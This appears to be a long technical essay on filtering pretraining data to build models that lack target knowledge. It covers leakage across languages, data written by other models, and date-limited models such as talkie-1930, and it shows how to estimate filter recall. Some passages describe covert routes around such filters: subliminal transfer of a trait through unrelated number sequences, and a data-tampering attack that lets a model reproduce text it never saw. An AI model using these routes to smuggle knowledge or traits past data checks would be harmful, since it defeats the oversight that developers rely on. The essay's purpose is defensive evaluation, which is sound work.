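Models trained on these corpora did surprisingly well in other languages. Blevins and Zettlemoyer tested them in more than 50 languages on predicting hidden words and labelling words by part of speech. In several languages, including German and Portuguese, T5 labelled words more accurately than a model deliberately trained on many languages. For RoBERTa, another supposedly English model, accuracy in a language correlated with the amount of that language in its training data, at 0.59 for the smaller version and 0.67 for the larger. Similarity to English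 was a weaker predictor. For T5, the correlation with the amount of text was only 0.13, which Blevins and Zettlemoyer attribute to how it splits unfamiliar scripts into tokens.

These results are correlational. Blevins and Zettlemoyer point out that the obvious next step is to retrain the models on text known to be entirely English, but they doubt anyone could produce such text at scale. The tests also measured grammar and word prediction, so they don't show that a few stray German pages can teach a model medicine.

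Yang and colleagues provide more direct evidence that facts can cross between languages. They translated the MMLU questions and options into Chinese and trained Llama 2 on them. The 13-billion-parameter model's MMLU score rose from 54.8% to 80.9%. They explain that this depends on the model's ability to translate. A reference model trained almost entirely on English might have too little German to learn anything from the leaflet, or to use what it learned when answering in English.

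An English blocklist applied as a plain text search catches foreign text only where the text contains the spelling of a listed term. "Glaucoma" is spelled the same in Spanish and Italian. The French "cataracte" contains the English word and would match unless the search requires whole words. The German term for cataract, *Grauer Star*, would not match. Text in Chinese or Arabic will usually match only if it leaves a drug name or technical term in English. The filter's recall could therefore be moderate for Spanish and close to zero for Chinese.

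If a builder filtered an English corpus and then machine-translated it, each document the filter missed could reappear in dozens of languages. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) presents about a trillion tokens of pretraining text translated across 36 languages, and warns that translated test questions can evade simple overlap checks.

The simplest safeguard for an English reference model is to delete every line that a language classifier marks as foreign, since losing that text does the model little harm. The classifier should check lines rather than whole documents because English pages can contain foreign passages. Blevins and Zettlemoyer read 200 of the lines their classifier had flagged in each corpus. Only three of the lines from C4 were plain English, compared with 55 from a corpus of stories, where the classifier had often flagged dialogue in non-standard English. Their sample measured the classifier's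 precision but can't show much about its recall, since they didn't read the lines it had passed as English. To look for the leaflet, a builder could translate the sample of target facts into the most common foreign languages and search the kept lines with multilingual embeddings, which did well on the Chinese questions.

### Short mentions in harmless documents

The memoir contains the word "cataracts" once, in a sentence about an aunt. That sentence makes the whole memoir count as target text, but a filter that requires two listed terms keeps it without further checks.

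About 375 million documents, most of the pretraining data that O'Brien and colleagues filtered, fell below this threshold. If one in a thousand of these contained a sentence of target text, the corpus would have about 375,000 such documents. The study describes the threshold inconsistently. It describes the filter as flagging documents with two or more terms, but also as taking no further action on documents without more than two. Anyone reusing the filter should check the code, because the second version would also pass every document with exactly two terms.

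Lowering the threshold to one would send the memoir to the classifier, which might still miss the sentence. Suppose a classifier averages the scores of a document's sentences. The sentence about cataracts scores 0.9, and the other 199 sentences in the chapter score 0.001 each. The average is 0.0055, below the removal threshold of 0.0105 that O'Brien and colleagues used. In a chunk of 20 sentences, the average would be 0.046, and the filter would remove the memoir. Real classifiers don't just average, but a model that gives a long passage one score can still give a single sentence too little weight. Scoring each chunk separately, as O'Brien and colleagues did, reduces this problem. Filters that remove individual tokens can delete the sentence and keep the rest of the memoir.

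This doesn't show that short mentions teach a model much. The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered text scored at chance on one version of their biology test, even though hundreds of millions of documents had passed without review. That is some evidence that short mentions taught them little of what the test measured. But the test covered specialised knowledge that people rarely mention in passing. Cataracts come up in memoirs, novels, obituaries and travel writing, so the risk is probably greater for everyday medicine than for virology. A direct test would be to train two models on the same filtered corpus, deleting the sentences with a single listed term from one copy, and compare their answers.

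A builder can check for this route with fairly little effort by running a text search for every kept document that contains exactly one listed term, then having a person or language model read a sample of the sentences around those terms. This won't find mentions in plain language, which need the search for paraphrases.

Another option is to skip the blocklist and run the classifier on every document. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that their classifier used 0.83% as much computation as training the model, but it ran only on the documents the blocklist had flagged, about one in twelve. Classifying every document would therefore take roughly 10% as much computation as training. This is probably an overestimate, because longer documents are more likely to contain two listed terms, so the flagged documents were probably longer than average.

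### Scattered fragments

Each forum post describes one person who takes steroid tablets and has had a cloudy lens replaced. No post states that steroids cause cataracts, but someone who read hundreds of them might notice how often steroid use and cataracts occur together, and a model might learn the same pattern. The posts describe a treatment for an eye disease, so they are missed text, and whatever the model infers from them counts as leakage.

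Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether models can make inferences like this. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances and directions between well-known cities and five unnamed places, with about 5,000 examples for each place. The places had labels such as "City 50337". One was Paris, but no training example identified it, and every known city was at least 2,000 kilometres from the place it was paired with. When asked which city a label stood for, the models gave the right name 56% of the time on average. They could also use what they had inferred to answer a multiple-choice question about what people commonly eat in the unnamed place. They gave the correct answer a probability of 57%, with foods from neighbouring countries as the other options.

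An experiment with coins is closer to the forum posts, because no single example proves anything. The training data contained only the results of individual flips. Distinguishing a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time, with 90% confidence, takes at least 122 flips. The models didn't answer questions about the coins very accurately, but those trained on the 80% coin consistently gave "80%" a higher probability than those trained on the 70% coin. In 22 of 24 cases, Treutlein and colleagues could tell from these probabilities which coin a GPT-3.5 model had been trained on.

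This is weaker evidence about filtered corpora for several reasons. The models had already learned geography from ordinary training and only had to connect a new label to a city they knew. The training examples all had the same purpose and similar formats, whereas in a web corpus the forum posts would be scattered among millions of unrelated pages. In most of the experiments, the hidden thing also had a name in the training data. When Treutlein and colleagues removed the names, in a task about pairs of mathematical functions, the models beat the baseline but did poorly in absolute terms. The team concluded that models of the time were unlikely to infer hidden facts in situations that matter for safety, because the inferences would be much more complex. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, so the risk may grow with capability, although the two models may also differ in design and in how OpenAI fine-tunes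 them.

A filter can also remove a passage but leave enough similar text for a model to reproduce the passage word for word. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web text. They gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and recorded when it produced the next 25 exactly. The 1.6-billion-parameter model did so for 151,598 passages. They deleted these passages from the corpus, trained a new model from scratch and ran the test again.

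When only exact copies were deleted, the new model could still complete up to 40% of the deleted passages. Stricter filters also deleted text that partly matched the passages. The strictest deleted any 50-token stretch that shared a run of five tokens with one of the passages, which reduced the share of passages the model could complete to about 1%. It also deleted 31% of the corpus, compared with 0.05% for the exact filter, which would be severe over-removal for a reference model.

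Liu and colleagues took a random sample of the surviving completions and found near-copies of every one in the original corpus. One was a standard definition of dyslexia. Others were website boilerplate, and under the strictest filter most were simple patterns such as counting in Roman numerals. When *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the exact-copy experiment with the model OLMo-2-1B, the memorised text also included many software licences and other boilerplate. Liu and colleagues found no case of a model creatively composing a passage from unrelated sources, so their experiment is stronger evidence about near-copies than about inference. It still matters for reference models, because a model retrained without the listed text reproduced some of it.

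Liu and colleagues also showed that someone could exploit this. They took short texts too recent for the models to have seen and created up to 2,000 damaged versions of each, replacing many tokens with random ones so that no long run survived. Even a model with 500 million parameters could reproduce the original after fine-tuning on versions with about half the tokens replaced. Cutting the text into short chunks worked much less well. The team did not achieve the same result with naturally occurring data, so this is mainly a concern if someone may have tampered with the corpus.

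A search that tolerates small differences can catch near-copies, for example by counting the edits needed to turn one passage into another. The forum posts are much harder to find. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that contamination can persist through discussion records and fragments of solutions that together point to an answer. Reading documents one at a time won't reveal this. A builder could instead group the kept documents that mention both steroids and eye operations, and ask a language model what can be inferred from them together.

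A negative result from that check wouldn't prove much, because models can learn things from training that they fail to work out from a prompt. Treutlein and colleagues put up to 200 of their training examples into GPT-3.5's prompt, without letting it reason step by step, and it did worse on every task than the fine-tuned models. A model that can reason step by step might be a better auditor.

### Text that a model has written

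Developers increasingly train models on text generated by other models, such as practice questions, worked answers and rewritten web pages. If the model that generates the text has the target knowledge, some of that knowledge can end up in the new corpus. The quiz in the example got through because the builder added it after filtering. Running the filter last would fix that, but a quiz in plain language could still get past the blocklist, as the newspaper column did.

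CodeAlpaca is a set of 20,000 instructions and answers that an OpenAI model wrote. Yang and colleagues found that it contained reworded versions of 21 of the 164 problems (12.8%) in HumanEval, a programming test. One asked for a program to add up the numbers from 1 to n, an exercise so common that the OpenAI model could have produced it without having seen the test. A reference model can learn from the exercise either way. Human-written data also contained reworded problems, and the highest rate that Yang and colleagues found, 18.9%, was in a sample of ordinary public code.

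Machine-written text may be a bigger problem because of its volume. Spiesberger and colleagues note that developers now often rephrase training data deliberately and at scale. The Olmo 3 corpus has relatively little rephrased text, so they expect semantic duplicates to be more common in other developers' private corpora. One missed document about steroids could become dozens of differently worded ones, each of which might also avoid the blocklist.

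Text might also carry a trait of the model that wrote it without mentioning that trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes an experiment by Cloud and colleagues (2025), who prompted one model to be obsessed with something, such as cats, while it continued number sequences. They then fine-tuned a second model on those numbers. The numbers never mentioned cats, so no blocklist or classifier could have detected the topic, but the second model sometimes became fond of cats too. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also showed it in a smaller open Qwen model. Another team found it in a smaller open Gemma model.

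There are two reasons to doubt that this effect extends to factual knowledge, though neither rules it out. First, the student model already knew what cats were, and the training changed how likely it was to mention them. A reference model would have to learn a new connection between steroids and cataracts. Second, the title of the 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. If that is right, the effect may not occur when someone trains a reference model from scratch.

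An experiment could test whether a teacher model can pass on facts through unrelated text. Researchers would take two teachers, identical except that only one had trained on ophthalmology, and have each write the same kind of text on other subjects. They would then train a new model on each set of text and ask both new models about eye disease. If the text carried facts, the model trained on the ophthalmology teacher's text would do better.

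Distillation, which trains a student to imitate a teacher's outputs, may leak more target knowledge than training on text the teacher wrote. The student often learns from the probability the teacher gives to every possible next word, which contains much more information than the words alone. Lee and colleagues avoided this risk in their Korean experiment by using a teacher that had never trained on Korean.

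A builder can take the same precaution with machine-written text by generating it with a filtered model. Failing that, the builder should record which model wrote each document and train a second reference model without the machine-written text, to see whether leaving it out changes the answers about eye disease.

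## Leakage in models trained only on old text

A builder can define the target knowledge by date instead of subject. If the target is everything that happened after 1930, the reference model trains only on text written by then, and it can describe a later event correctly only through a leak or a good guess. Historians want such models as a source of period views, and economists want them for testing forecasts on past events. Their leaks are unusually easy to recognise, because even a non-expert can see that a model with a 1930 cutoff shouldn't be able to describe the United Nations.

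In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) called training from scratch on old text "the only method guaranteed to be free of anachronism", though they acknowledged that some anachronism might be unavoidable. Later models trained this way have shown enough leakage to cast doubt on that guarantee.

### talkie-1930

The best-known model trained only on old text has 13 billion parameters and a cutoff at the end of 1930. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (*Introducing talkie*, 2026) trained it on 260 billion tokens of English books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They chose the date because older works are out of copyright in the United States. To remove later text, they built a classifier that uses n-grams to filter out documents that look anachronistic.

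The filter missed some later text. Talkie can give details of the Second World War and its aftermath, including the United Nations and the division of Germany. When a user asked who was president in 1936 and which laws he signed, it named Franklin Roosevelt and listed three acts from the New Deal, his economic programme. In their main text, Levine and colleagues report this leakage for an earlier version with 7 billion parameters, but in the example's caption they report it for the 13-billion-parameter model.

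They also describe models of this kind as "contamination-free by construction". That is plainly wrong for history, but it is reasonable for the benchmarks they are writing about, such as a Python programming test, since a stray document about Roosevelt won't teach a model to program.

### Wrong dates, late additions and modern transcription

Most leaks with a known cause came from misleading catalogue dates. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) describe training TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters and a 1913 cutoff. The model could state that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918, and an early version could also describe the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Nearly 98% of the corpus came from Harvard Library's digitised books. The catalogue date of a single book is its year of printing, but for a periodical it may be the year the series began, so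 later volumes can pass a date filter. The likely sources of the two leaks were a volume of *Mineral Resources of the United States*, which began in 1882, and one of the *Journal of the House of Representatives*, which began in 1789. Outsiders can't trace talkie's leaks to their sources because its developers released the model without its training text. The programmer Willison (2026) hoped they would publish the text later.

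Some catalogue dates are wrong. Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, built a corpus of Polish text from 1800 to 1918 and checked the records of 3,978 documents from outside the Polish digital libraries. Thirteen were scans from a lending collection of modern books still in copyright, and none could be identified from the date field.

Modern translations of old books also passed Kocur's filter, because part of the corpus came from an online library that classifies literature by the period of the original work. Kocur found 90 documents, 0.04% of the corpus by size, that were certainly too late, including 11 volumes of Proust in a translation from the late 1930s. The upper limit for that library is 0.38%, which counts every translation whose translator lived past 1918 and every other work whose author did. Kocur made this check after training the models, so they had already learned from these documents.

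Old books may contain later additions, such as a modern editor's introduction or footnotes, a library's ownership stamp, or a scanning company's notice. Luo and colleagues mention a model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 that produces the phrase "Digitized by Google". A classifier that judges whole documents can easily miss a few added lines in a long book, just as a topic filter misses a short mention of its topic.

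Transcription is a less obvious source of leakage. Newer text-recognition systems for old print use a language model to predict the words from an image of the page. They make fewer mistakes than older software, but Levine and colleagues found that they tend to insert modern facts. Checking the catalogue would not reveal these insertions, because the page itself is correctly dated. Levine and colleagues are developing their own recognition system for historical text.

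Searching for later years and words helps, but it also flags some text that really is old. Kocur found a 1908 loan with repayments until 1968, a 1905 comic story set in 1953, and an encyclopaedia in which text-recognition software had misread 1289 as 1989. "Stalin" appeared as a surname in the press of 1914. Kocur therefore removed a document for its dates only if it also used enough of the spelling that later became standard.

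### Modern models in later training

The further training that turns a base model into a chatbot can introduce modern knowledge even when the corpus is clean. Levine and colleagues first trained talkie on question-and-answer pairs drawn from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopaedias. They then trained it to give answers that a modern model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, rated highly, and finished with conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. They acknowledge that this made its behaviour less authentic. After the rating stage, the 7-billion-parameter version answered in the style of internet lists.

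It is harder to establish whether facts leaked too. Luo and colleagues tested several old-text models on 1,744 events between 1700 and 2025. Each question described an event and asked what it was and when it happened. Another model graded the answers by two standards. The relaxed standard required at least one correct detail that was not in the question, and the strict standard also required the right year.

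| Model | Before cutoff, relaxed | Before cutoff, strict | After cutoff, relaxed | After cutoff, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie-1930, base | 8.8% | 2.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| talkie-1930, chat | 53.3% | 34.5% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| TypewriterLM, base | 6.1% | 0.9% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| TypewriterLM, chat | 20.3% | 6.2% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM (1875 cutoff) | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Chat training tripled talkie's relaxed score on later events, from about three questions in 1,025 to about nine. But its score on earlier events rose sixfold, so the training probably just made the model better at expressing what it already knew, including leaked facts. TypewriterLM's score on later events also rose slightly, even though Luo and colleagues had restricted its training answers to common function words and words from old source passages. There are too few correct answers to rule out that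 Claude taught talkie some facts. Repeating the later training with a model trained only on old text as the judge would be a better test, and Levine and colleagues hope to use such judges in future.

The zeros in the table don't prove that those models are free of leaks. TimeCapsuleLLM showed no leaks, but it could hardly answer questions about its own period either. The chat version of talkie scored zero under the strict standard even though its developers had already found leaks in it. A leaked fact shows up only if the test covers it and the model can recall it well enough to pass.

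### The modern twin

To test how training on old text affected talkie's abilities, Levine and colleagues trained a second model on modern web text, with the same architecture and the same amount of computation. The two models did about equally well on language understanding and numeracy, but talkie was well behind on tests of knowledge. Removing the questions that were anachronistic for 1930 roughly halved the gap.

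So talkie was still behind on questions that its corpus could in principle have answered, but the gap was about half as large. Levine and colleagues suspect that poor transcription and a different mix of subjects caused the remaining gap. In a separate experiment, models trained on old text transcribed by conventional text-recognition software learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same text. Cleaning the software's output with simple rules raised this to 70%.

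An evaluator who used the full set of questions would mistake much of this general weakness for ignorance of the years after 1930. The filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues trained are easier to interpret because they share most of their training text with the unfiltered model, whereas talkie and its twin were trained on entirely different corpora.

### Date-limited models in finance

A model that has read about a stock-market crash can't be fairly tested on predicting it. *DatedGPT* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) therefore trained twelve models of 1.3 billion parameters, one for each cutoff year from 2013 to 2024, on about 100 billion tokens each. It filtered web pages by the date a crawler collected them. A page collected in 2015 may have been online since the 1990s, but it can't describe what happened in 2016. The crawl date is therefore safer than a catalogue's publication date,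 which can be earlier than the text.

Their leak test measures how well a model predicts company news headlines from each quarter. Prediction gets steadily worse after the cutoff, as it should if the model was trained on no later news. This is good evidence against a large leak, but a few stray documents would barely change an average over many headlines. Levine and colleagues found a similar change after 1930 when they tested talkie on nearly 5,000 historical events, yet information about the United Nations had still leaked into talkie. Luo and colleagues also conclude that such scores can't rule out leaks.

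Yan and colleagues estimated the effect of later knowledge by having the models classify 61,290 headlines as good, bad or neutral for a company's share price. With models trained only on text from earlier years, a one-standard-deviation rise in the rating was associated with a next-day return 0.283 percentage points higher. Using the 2024 model for every year raised this to 0.330. They attribute the increase to knowledge of what happened next. Some of it could come from better general ability, since the 2024 model also scored somewhat higher than the 2013 model on ordinary benchmarks.

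He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, used a more direct test on their own series of models, which have cutoffs from 1999 to 2024. They listed three consecutive American presidents and asked each model for the next. No model named the right winner of an election after its cutoff. But there were at most five such elections per model, and the models often repeated an earlier president, sometimes even for elections they should have known about. A model with a moderate leak could therefore also fail to name the later winners.

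### Telling a leak from a good guess

A model can correctly answer a question about later events without any leakage. An almanac printed in 1930 could give the date of an eclipse in 1932. Roosevelt was already governor of New York in 1930, so a model trained only on text up to that year might predict that he would become president, but it could hardly predict the name of the Agricultural Adjustment Act. Arbitrary names and dates are the best evidence of leakage because they can't be inferred from the earlier text.

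Partly wrong answers can still reveal a leak. In its answer about Roosevelt, talkie dated the Agricultural Adjustment Act to 1935, two years late. A strict test would mark the date wrong, but the Act's name alone is convincing evidence of a leak. TypewriterLM linked the founding of the International Labour Organization to a 1919 conference in Washington. The organisation held its first conference there that year, so this is probably a leak, though Luo and colleagues have not found the source.

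A model that is truly ignorant of an event answers quite differently from one with leakage. When Kocur asked the largest Polish model when the Berlin Wall fell, it answered 1896 and described a building collapse that had killed a crown prince. It dated Poland's entry into the European Union to 1669, apparently treating the EU as a dynastic union.

Forecasts are harder to judge because the answer is a probability. Researchers often compare a model's accuracy on events before and after its cutoff and treat better results on the earlier events as a sign of leakage. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, made a similar comparison with five leading models, using only questions whose outcomes came after the cutoff. Four of the five still did better on the older questions, although no outcome could have leaked. Models know more about the period just before their cutoff,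 which helps them with events soon after it.

Zhang and Stadie also worked out where a leak would make the most difference. They score a forecast by its squared error, the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Let *b* be the squared error of a forecast made without leaked information, and suppose a leak moves that forecast a fraction *w* of the way towards the outcome. The squared error is then (1 − *w*)²*b*, so the leak reduces it by *b* × *w*(2 − *w*).

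| Honest forecast of an event that happened | Honest error | Error after a half-strength leak (*w* = 0.5) | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.0025 | 0.0075 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

A half-strength leak removes three quarters of the error in both cases, but the absolute reduction is 64 times larger for the surprising event. A test for leaks should therefore focus on outcomes that well-informed people at the time did not expect. To estimate the total effect, Zhang and Stadie look for a sudden jump in error at a known cutoff, or compare the model with one known to have no leakage for that period.

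### What carries over to topic filters

Periodicals cause a similar problem when filtering by subject. A catalogue may list a magazine under gardening even though it runs a monthly column on eye disease. Filtering by labels for whole publications will miss the column, so the filter has to examine the text itself. Transcription and chat training can also add target knowledge to a topic-filtered model.

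Kocur's method of choosing test words is worth copying. The filter had removed documents containing certain modern words, so a test on those words would partly measure the effect of filtering for them. Kocur added 14 words that were not in the filter, including the Polish words for "penicillin", "radar" and "helicopter". The largest model predicted these about as poorly as the filter's words, at 4.00 and 3.95 bits per byte respectively, compared with 0.89 for words from the period. Someone building a model without ophthalmology knowledge could likewise test it on ophthalmology terms that are not on the blocklist.

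Arbitrary facts are useful here too. A model might work out from general optics why glasses correct short sight, but it can't work out the brand name of an eye drop. The evidence is still weaker than with a date cutoff, because a brand name could appear in a permitted text, such as a company's annual report. A text can belong to several subjects at once, but it was written at a particular time, even if the catalogue gives the wrong date.

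Topic-filtered models probably leak more than date-limited models, whose leak rates are low. A correctly applied 1930 cutoff removes every mention of the United Nations, however brief, but a topic filter lets many short mentions through.

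## Measuring how much the filter missed

Filter recall is the share of the target text that a filter removes. Without an estimate of it, we cannot tell a filter that missed only a few memoirs and forum posts from one that removed every journal article but missed half of everything else. O'Brien and colleagues published high recall estimates for the blocklist in their Deep Ignorance filter, but their test sets could hardly have produced low ones.

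### The Deep Ignorance figures

The researchers tested the blocklist on two sets of labelled documents. The first contains scientific papers and machine-written versions of them, and the second adds documents from the web.

| Test set | Target documents | Harmless documents | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers and rewrites | 9,782 | 12,884 | 98.02% | 58.28% |
| Papers, rewrites and web documents | 10,809 | 19,521 | 98.21% | 44.02% |

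O'Brien and colleagues call this near-perfect recall and take it as a sign that the filter probably removes the vast majority of target documents.

They give no such figures for the classifier, only its training settings and threshold, so nobody can calculate the two-stage filter's recall. If the classifier caught 95% of the target documents it received (an invented figure), the two-stage filter would catch 95% of 98%, or about 93%, of all target documents.

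### Where the test documents came from

The test sets contain 2,444 target papers from the same collection as the papers that supplied the blocklist's terms. Keeping the two groups separate was good practice, because it let the test show that the blocklist works on papers it was not built from. But papers in one field share a vocabulary, so a list of terms from 15,000 ophthalmology papers would flag almost any other ophthalmology paper. The same list could still miss a newspaper column that calls cataracts "cloudy lenses".

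Another 7,338 target documents are machine rewrites of those papers as lectures, exams and articles. These rewrites make up three quarters of the target text in the first set. Adding them was sensible, but a rewrite of a technical paper is likely to keep many of its terms. A columnist's account of her own cataract operation doesn't start from a paper, so it may use fewer of those terms.

The last 1,027 target documents can't be used to measure how much the blocklist missed, although they are real web pages and ought to be the most informative. The researchers had a language model label only web documents that the blocklist had already flagged, about 75,000 in all, so the blocklist couldn't have missed any of the 1,027.

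The published percentages confirm that the blocklist flagged every web document in the test, whether target or harmless. Recall was 98.02% on 9,782 target documents and 98.21% on 10,809, which works out to 194 misses each time, so adding 1,027 web documents added no misses. False alarms rose by about 6,635, which matches, within rounding, the 6,637 harmless web documents in the second set. Recall rose slightly only because the second set includes extra target documents that the blocklist was certain to catch.

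### Verification bias

Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. Suppose a clinic measures the eye pressure of 10,000 people and gives a full examination only to those with high readings. Of the 100 people who have glaucoma, 60 have high pressure and 40 have normal pressure, which can happen with glaucoma. (The counts are invented.) The examinations find the 60 cases with high pressure, so the pressure test seems to catch every case. It actually missed 40, but the clinic doesn't know this because it never fully examined those people.

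The blocklist determined which web pages the language model labelled. A plain-language page with none of the listed terms was never labelled, so it couldn't count as a miss. The web part of the test set therefore can't show whether the blocklist's real recall on web text is 98% or 50%.

The labels are still useful for estimating the blocklist's precision on web documents. Across the training, validation and test data, the language model labeled 8,538 of 74,865 flagged web documents as target text. If these documents were typical, only about 11% of the web documents that the blocklist-only filter removed were target text, far below the precision in either test set. The flagged web documents would also suit a test of the classifier, because the two-stage filter applies it only to flagged documents.

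A clinic would correct verification bias by also examining a random sample of people with normal readings. A builder can likewise label a random sample of the documents the filter kept.

### What other developers publish

O'Brien and colleagues complained in 2025 that some developers reported filtering their data for safety, but none described their methods or how much they removed. A few developers have since published more detail, but they rarely report the filter's recall on real web text.

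*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, a 2025 report from Anthropic by Chen, Tucker and colleagues, describes filters for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers had no labelled documents, so they generated some with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model answered ordinary chemistry and biology questions to produce the harmless documents, and a version trained only to be helpful answered WMDP questions to produce the harmful ones. The best classifier, a large model working from written instructions, had an F1 score of 0.96. A much smaller model trained on labelled examples scored 0.94.

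F1 combines precision and recall, so a score of 0.96 is compatible with any recall between about 92% and 100%. The larger problem is that the same family of models wrote both kinds of test document as answers to exam questions, and real web pages vary much more.

Training experiments gave a different ranking. The large model took too much compute to run on the whole corpus, so Chen and colleagues compared three filters based on the small one: the small model alone, the small model plus a list of names, and a two-step filter that combined the small and large models. The two-step filter did worst, and models trained on its output scored slightly higher on the harmful questions than models trained on unfiltered data. The small model alone did as well as any. At the chosen threshold, filtering with it reduced accuracy on the harmful questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing would give 25%.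 Chen and colleagues suggest that real documents may differ too much from the synthetic ones for the test scores to predict training results. They also found the right kind of content in samples of what the filter had flagged, but this is evidence only about precision.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) has the same limitation. The project used a classifier to score web documents for harmfulness, and counted 4.7% of them as harmful. An audit confirmed the most severe score for only about 3% of the documents that had received it. Of 1,000 documents with the next two scores down, it raised only three to the most severe score. Both samples came from documents already classed as harmful, so, as the paper acknowledges, the audit doesn't measure how many harmful documents scored too low.

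Other developers judge how much a filter missed from its design. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) used keyword rules to remove discussion of AI from a corpus, and flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data. The paper cites its choice to favour recall over precision as the reason for confidence that most such discussion is gone. That choice probably helps, but removing a large share of the documents is weak evidence of high recall, because a filter that deleted 9.30% of documents at random would have a recall of about 9.30%.

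### Labelling documents before filtering them

Glarou and Jaggi avoided verification bias by labelling documents before applying the filter. They drew 50,000 documents at random from their educational web corpus, had a language model label each one, and split them into training, development and test data. The labels didn't depend on the filter, so a miss was any medical document in the test data that the filter kept.

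The same classifier had a very different recall at each of three thresholds.

| Purpose of the threshold | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Picking text that is almost certainly medical | 51% | 94% |
| Best balance (highest F1) | 85% | about 72% |
| Filtering the corpus | 99% | 45% |

The 72% precision is calculated from the recall in that row and the classifier's F1 score of 0.78. A recall figure is useful only when reported with its threshold. The most balanced threshold here would leave 15% of medical documents in the corpus.

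The 99% is more believable than the Deep Ignorance figure as an estimate for web text, but it has two weaknesses. First, it measures agreement with a language model's labels, and that model had an F1 score of only 0.89 when Glarou and Jaggi compared it with their own labels on 300 documents. With that score, the model could have missed up to 20% of medical documents. Second, the classifier was trained on the same model's labels, so if the model misses some kind of medical text, the classifier will probably miss it too, and the test won't count this as an error.

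The second weakness is the narrow definition. The labeller judged each document by its subject, so a memoir with one sentence about cataracts would count as harmless. The definition also excluded psychiatry, public health and pregnancy. The same filter would have lower recall under a specification like the one for ophthalmology, which counts a document as target text if it contains a single sentence about treatment.

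Random sampling worked well here partly because medical text was common in the corpus. The figures imply that roughly 9% of the corpus was medical, so 50,000 random documents would include about 4,500 medical ones. If only one document in 1,000 were target text, the same sample would include about 50, and only a fraction of those would be in the test data.

### Sampling the kept documents

For a rarer target, a builder can estimate the two parts of recall separately. The builder reads a sample of removed documents to estimate how many target documents the filter caught, and a sample of kept documents to estimate the pass-through rate, which is the share of kept documents that are target documents. Multiplying that rate by the number of kept documents gives the number the filter missed. Estimating the pass-through rate takes a large sample.

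Suppose someone reads a random sample of *n* kept documents and finds no target text. If a fraction *p* of all kept documents contains target text, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, which is therefore the upper limit on *p* at 95% confidence. For 3,000 documents, the limit is about one in 1,000.

A clean sample of 3,000 would still allow one missed document in every 1,000 that passed the blocklist. About 375 million documents in the Deep Ignorance pretraining corpus passed, so that would be about 375,000 missed documents. The next table uses an invented figure of 2 million for the target documents the filter caught.

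| Kept documents read, all harmless | Missed documents still possible | Lowest recall still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 375,000 | 84.2% |
| 10,000 | 112,000 | 94.7% |
| 30,000 | 37,000 | 98.2% |
| 56,000 | 20,000 | 99.0% |

The recall estimate depends on how many target documents the filter caught. If 11% of everything the blocklist flagged was target text, as the language model's labels suggest, the filter caught about 3.9 million target documents. Finding no target text in a sample of 3,000 unflagged documents would then put recall at 91% or higher.

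Even a sample of 56,000 documents would probably not be enough to demonstrate 99% recall. If recall were exactly 99%, the sample would contain three target documents on average, and it would contain none only one time in 20. With three target documents, the lower limit on recall would drop to about 97.5%. The builder can expect a sample with no target documents only if recall is well above 99%.

Reading 56,000 documents at one a minute would take over 900 hours. Reading only the most suspicious documents, such as those with exactly one listed term, is faster and a good way to find missed text, but it can't replace the random sample. Suppose 5 million kept documents have one listed term, and the builder reads 3,000 of them and finds that 60 are target text. The estimate for this group is then 100,000 missed documents. The other 370 million kept documents could contain hundreds of thousands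 more, and the builder can't estimate how many without sampling them too.

### Errors in the labels

Using a language model to read the documents makes a large sample practical, but its mistakes matter far more when target text is rare. As a hypothetical example, suppose that one in 10,000 documents the filter kept is target text, and that the model recognises 90% of target documents and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, which would be respectable rates for a labeller.

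| | In a sample of 56,000 | The model flags |
|---|---|---|
| Target documents | about 6 | about 5 |
| Harmless documents | about 55,994 | about 560 |

Treating these labels as correct would give a pass-through rate of 1%, a hundred times the true rate. With 2 million documents caught, estimated recall would be 35% instead of the true 98%.

The standard correction gives the true rate as (*a* − *f*)/(*s* − *f*), where *a* is the share of the sample that the model flags, *s* is the share of target documents it correctly flags, and *f* is the share of harmless documents it wrongly flags. In this example, the correction gives the right answer if the builder puts *f* at exactly 1%. If the builder puts it at 0.9%, the estimated rate is 12 times too high, and at 1.1% the estimate is negative. A few hundred hand-labelled documents are too few to measure *f* that precisely.

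A better approach is to have people read the 565 or so flagged documents, which removes most of the false alarms with about 1% of the work of reading everything. This still misses any target text that the model didn't flag, so the builder also needs to estimate the model's recall, the share of target documents it flags, using documents that people have already identified as target text. If recall is 90%, five confirmed documents imply about 5.6 in the sample. The same adjustment applies when no target text is found, so the upper limit from a sample of 3,000 documents rises from 375,000 missed documents to about 417,000.

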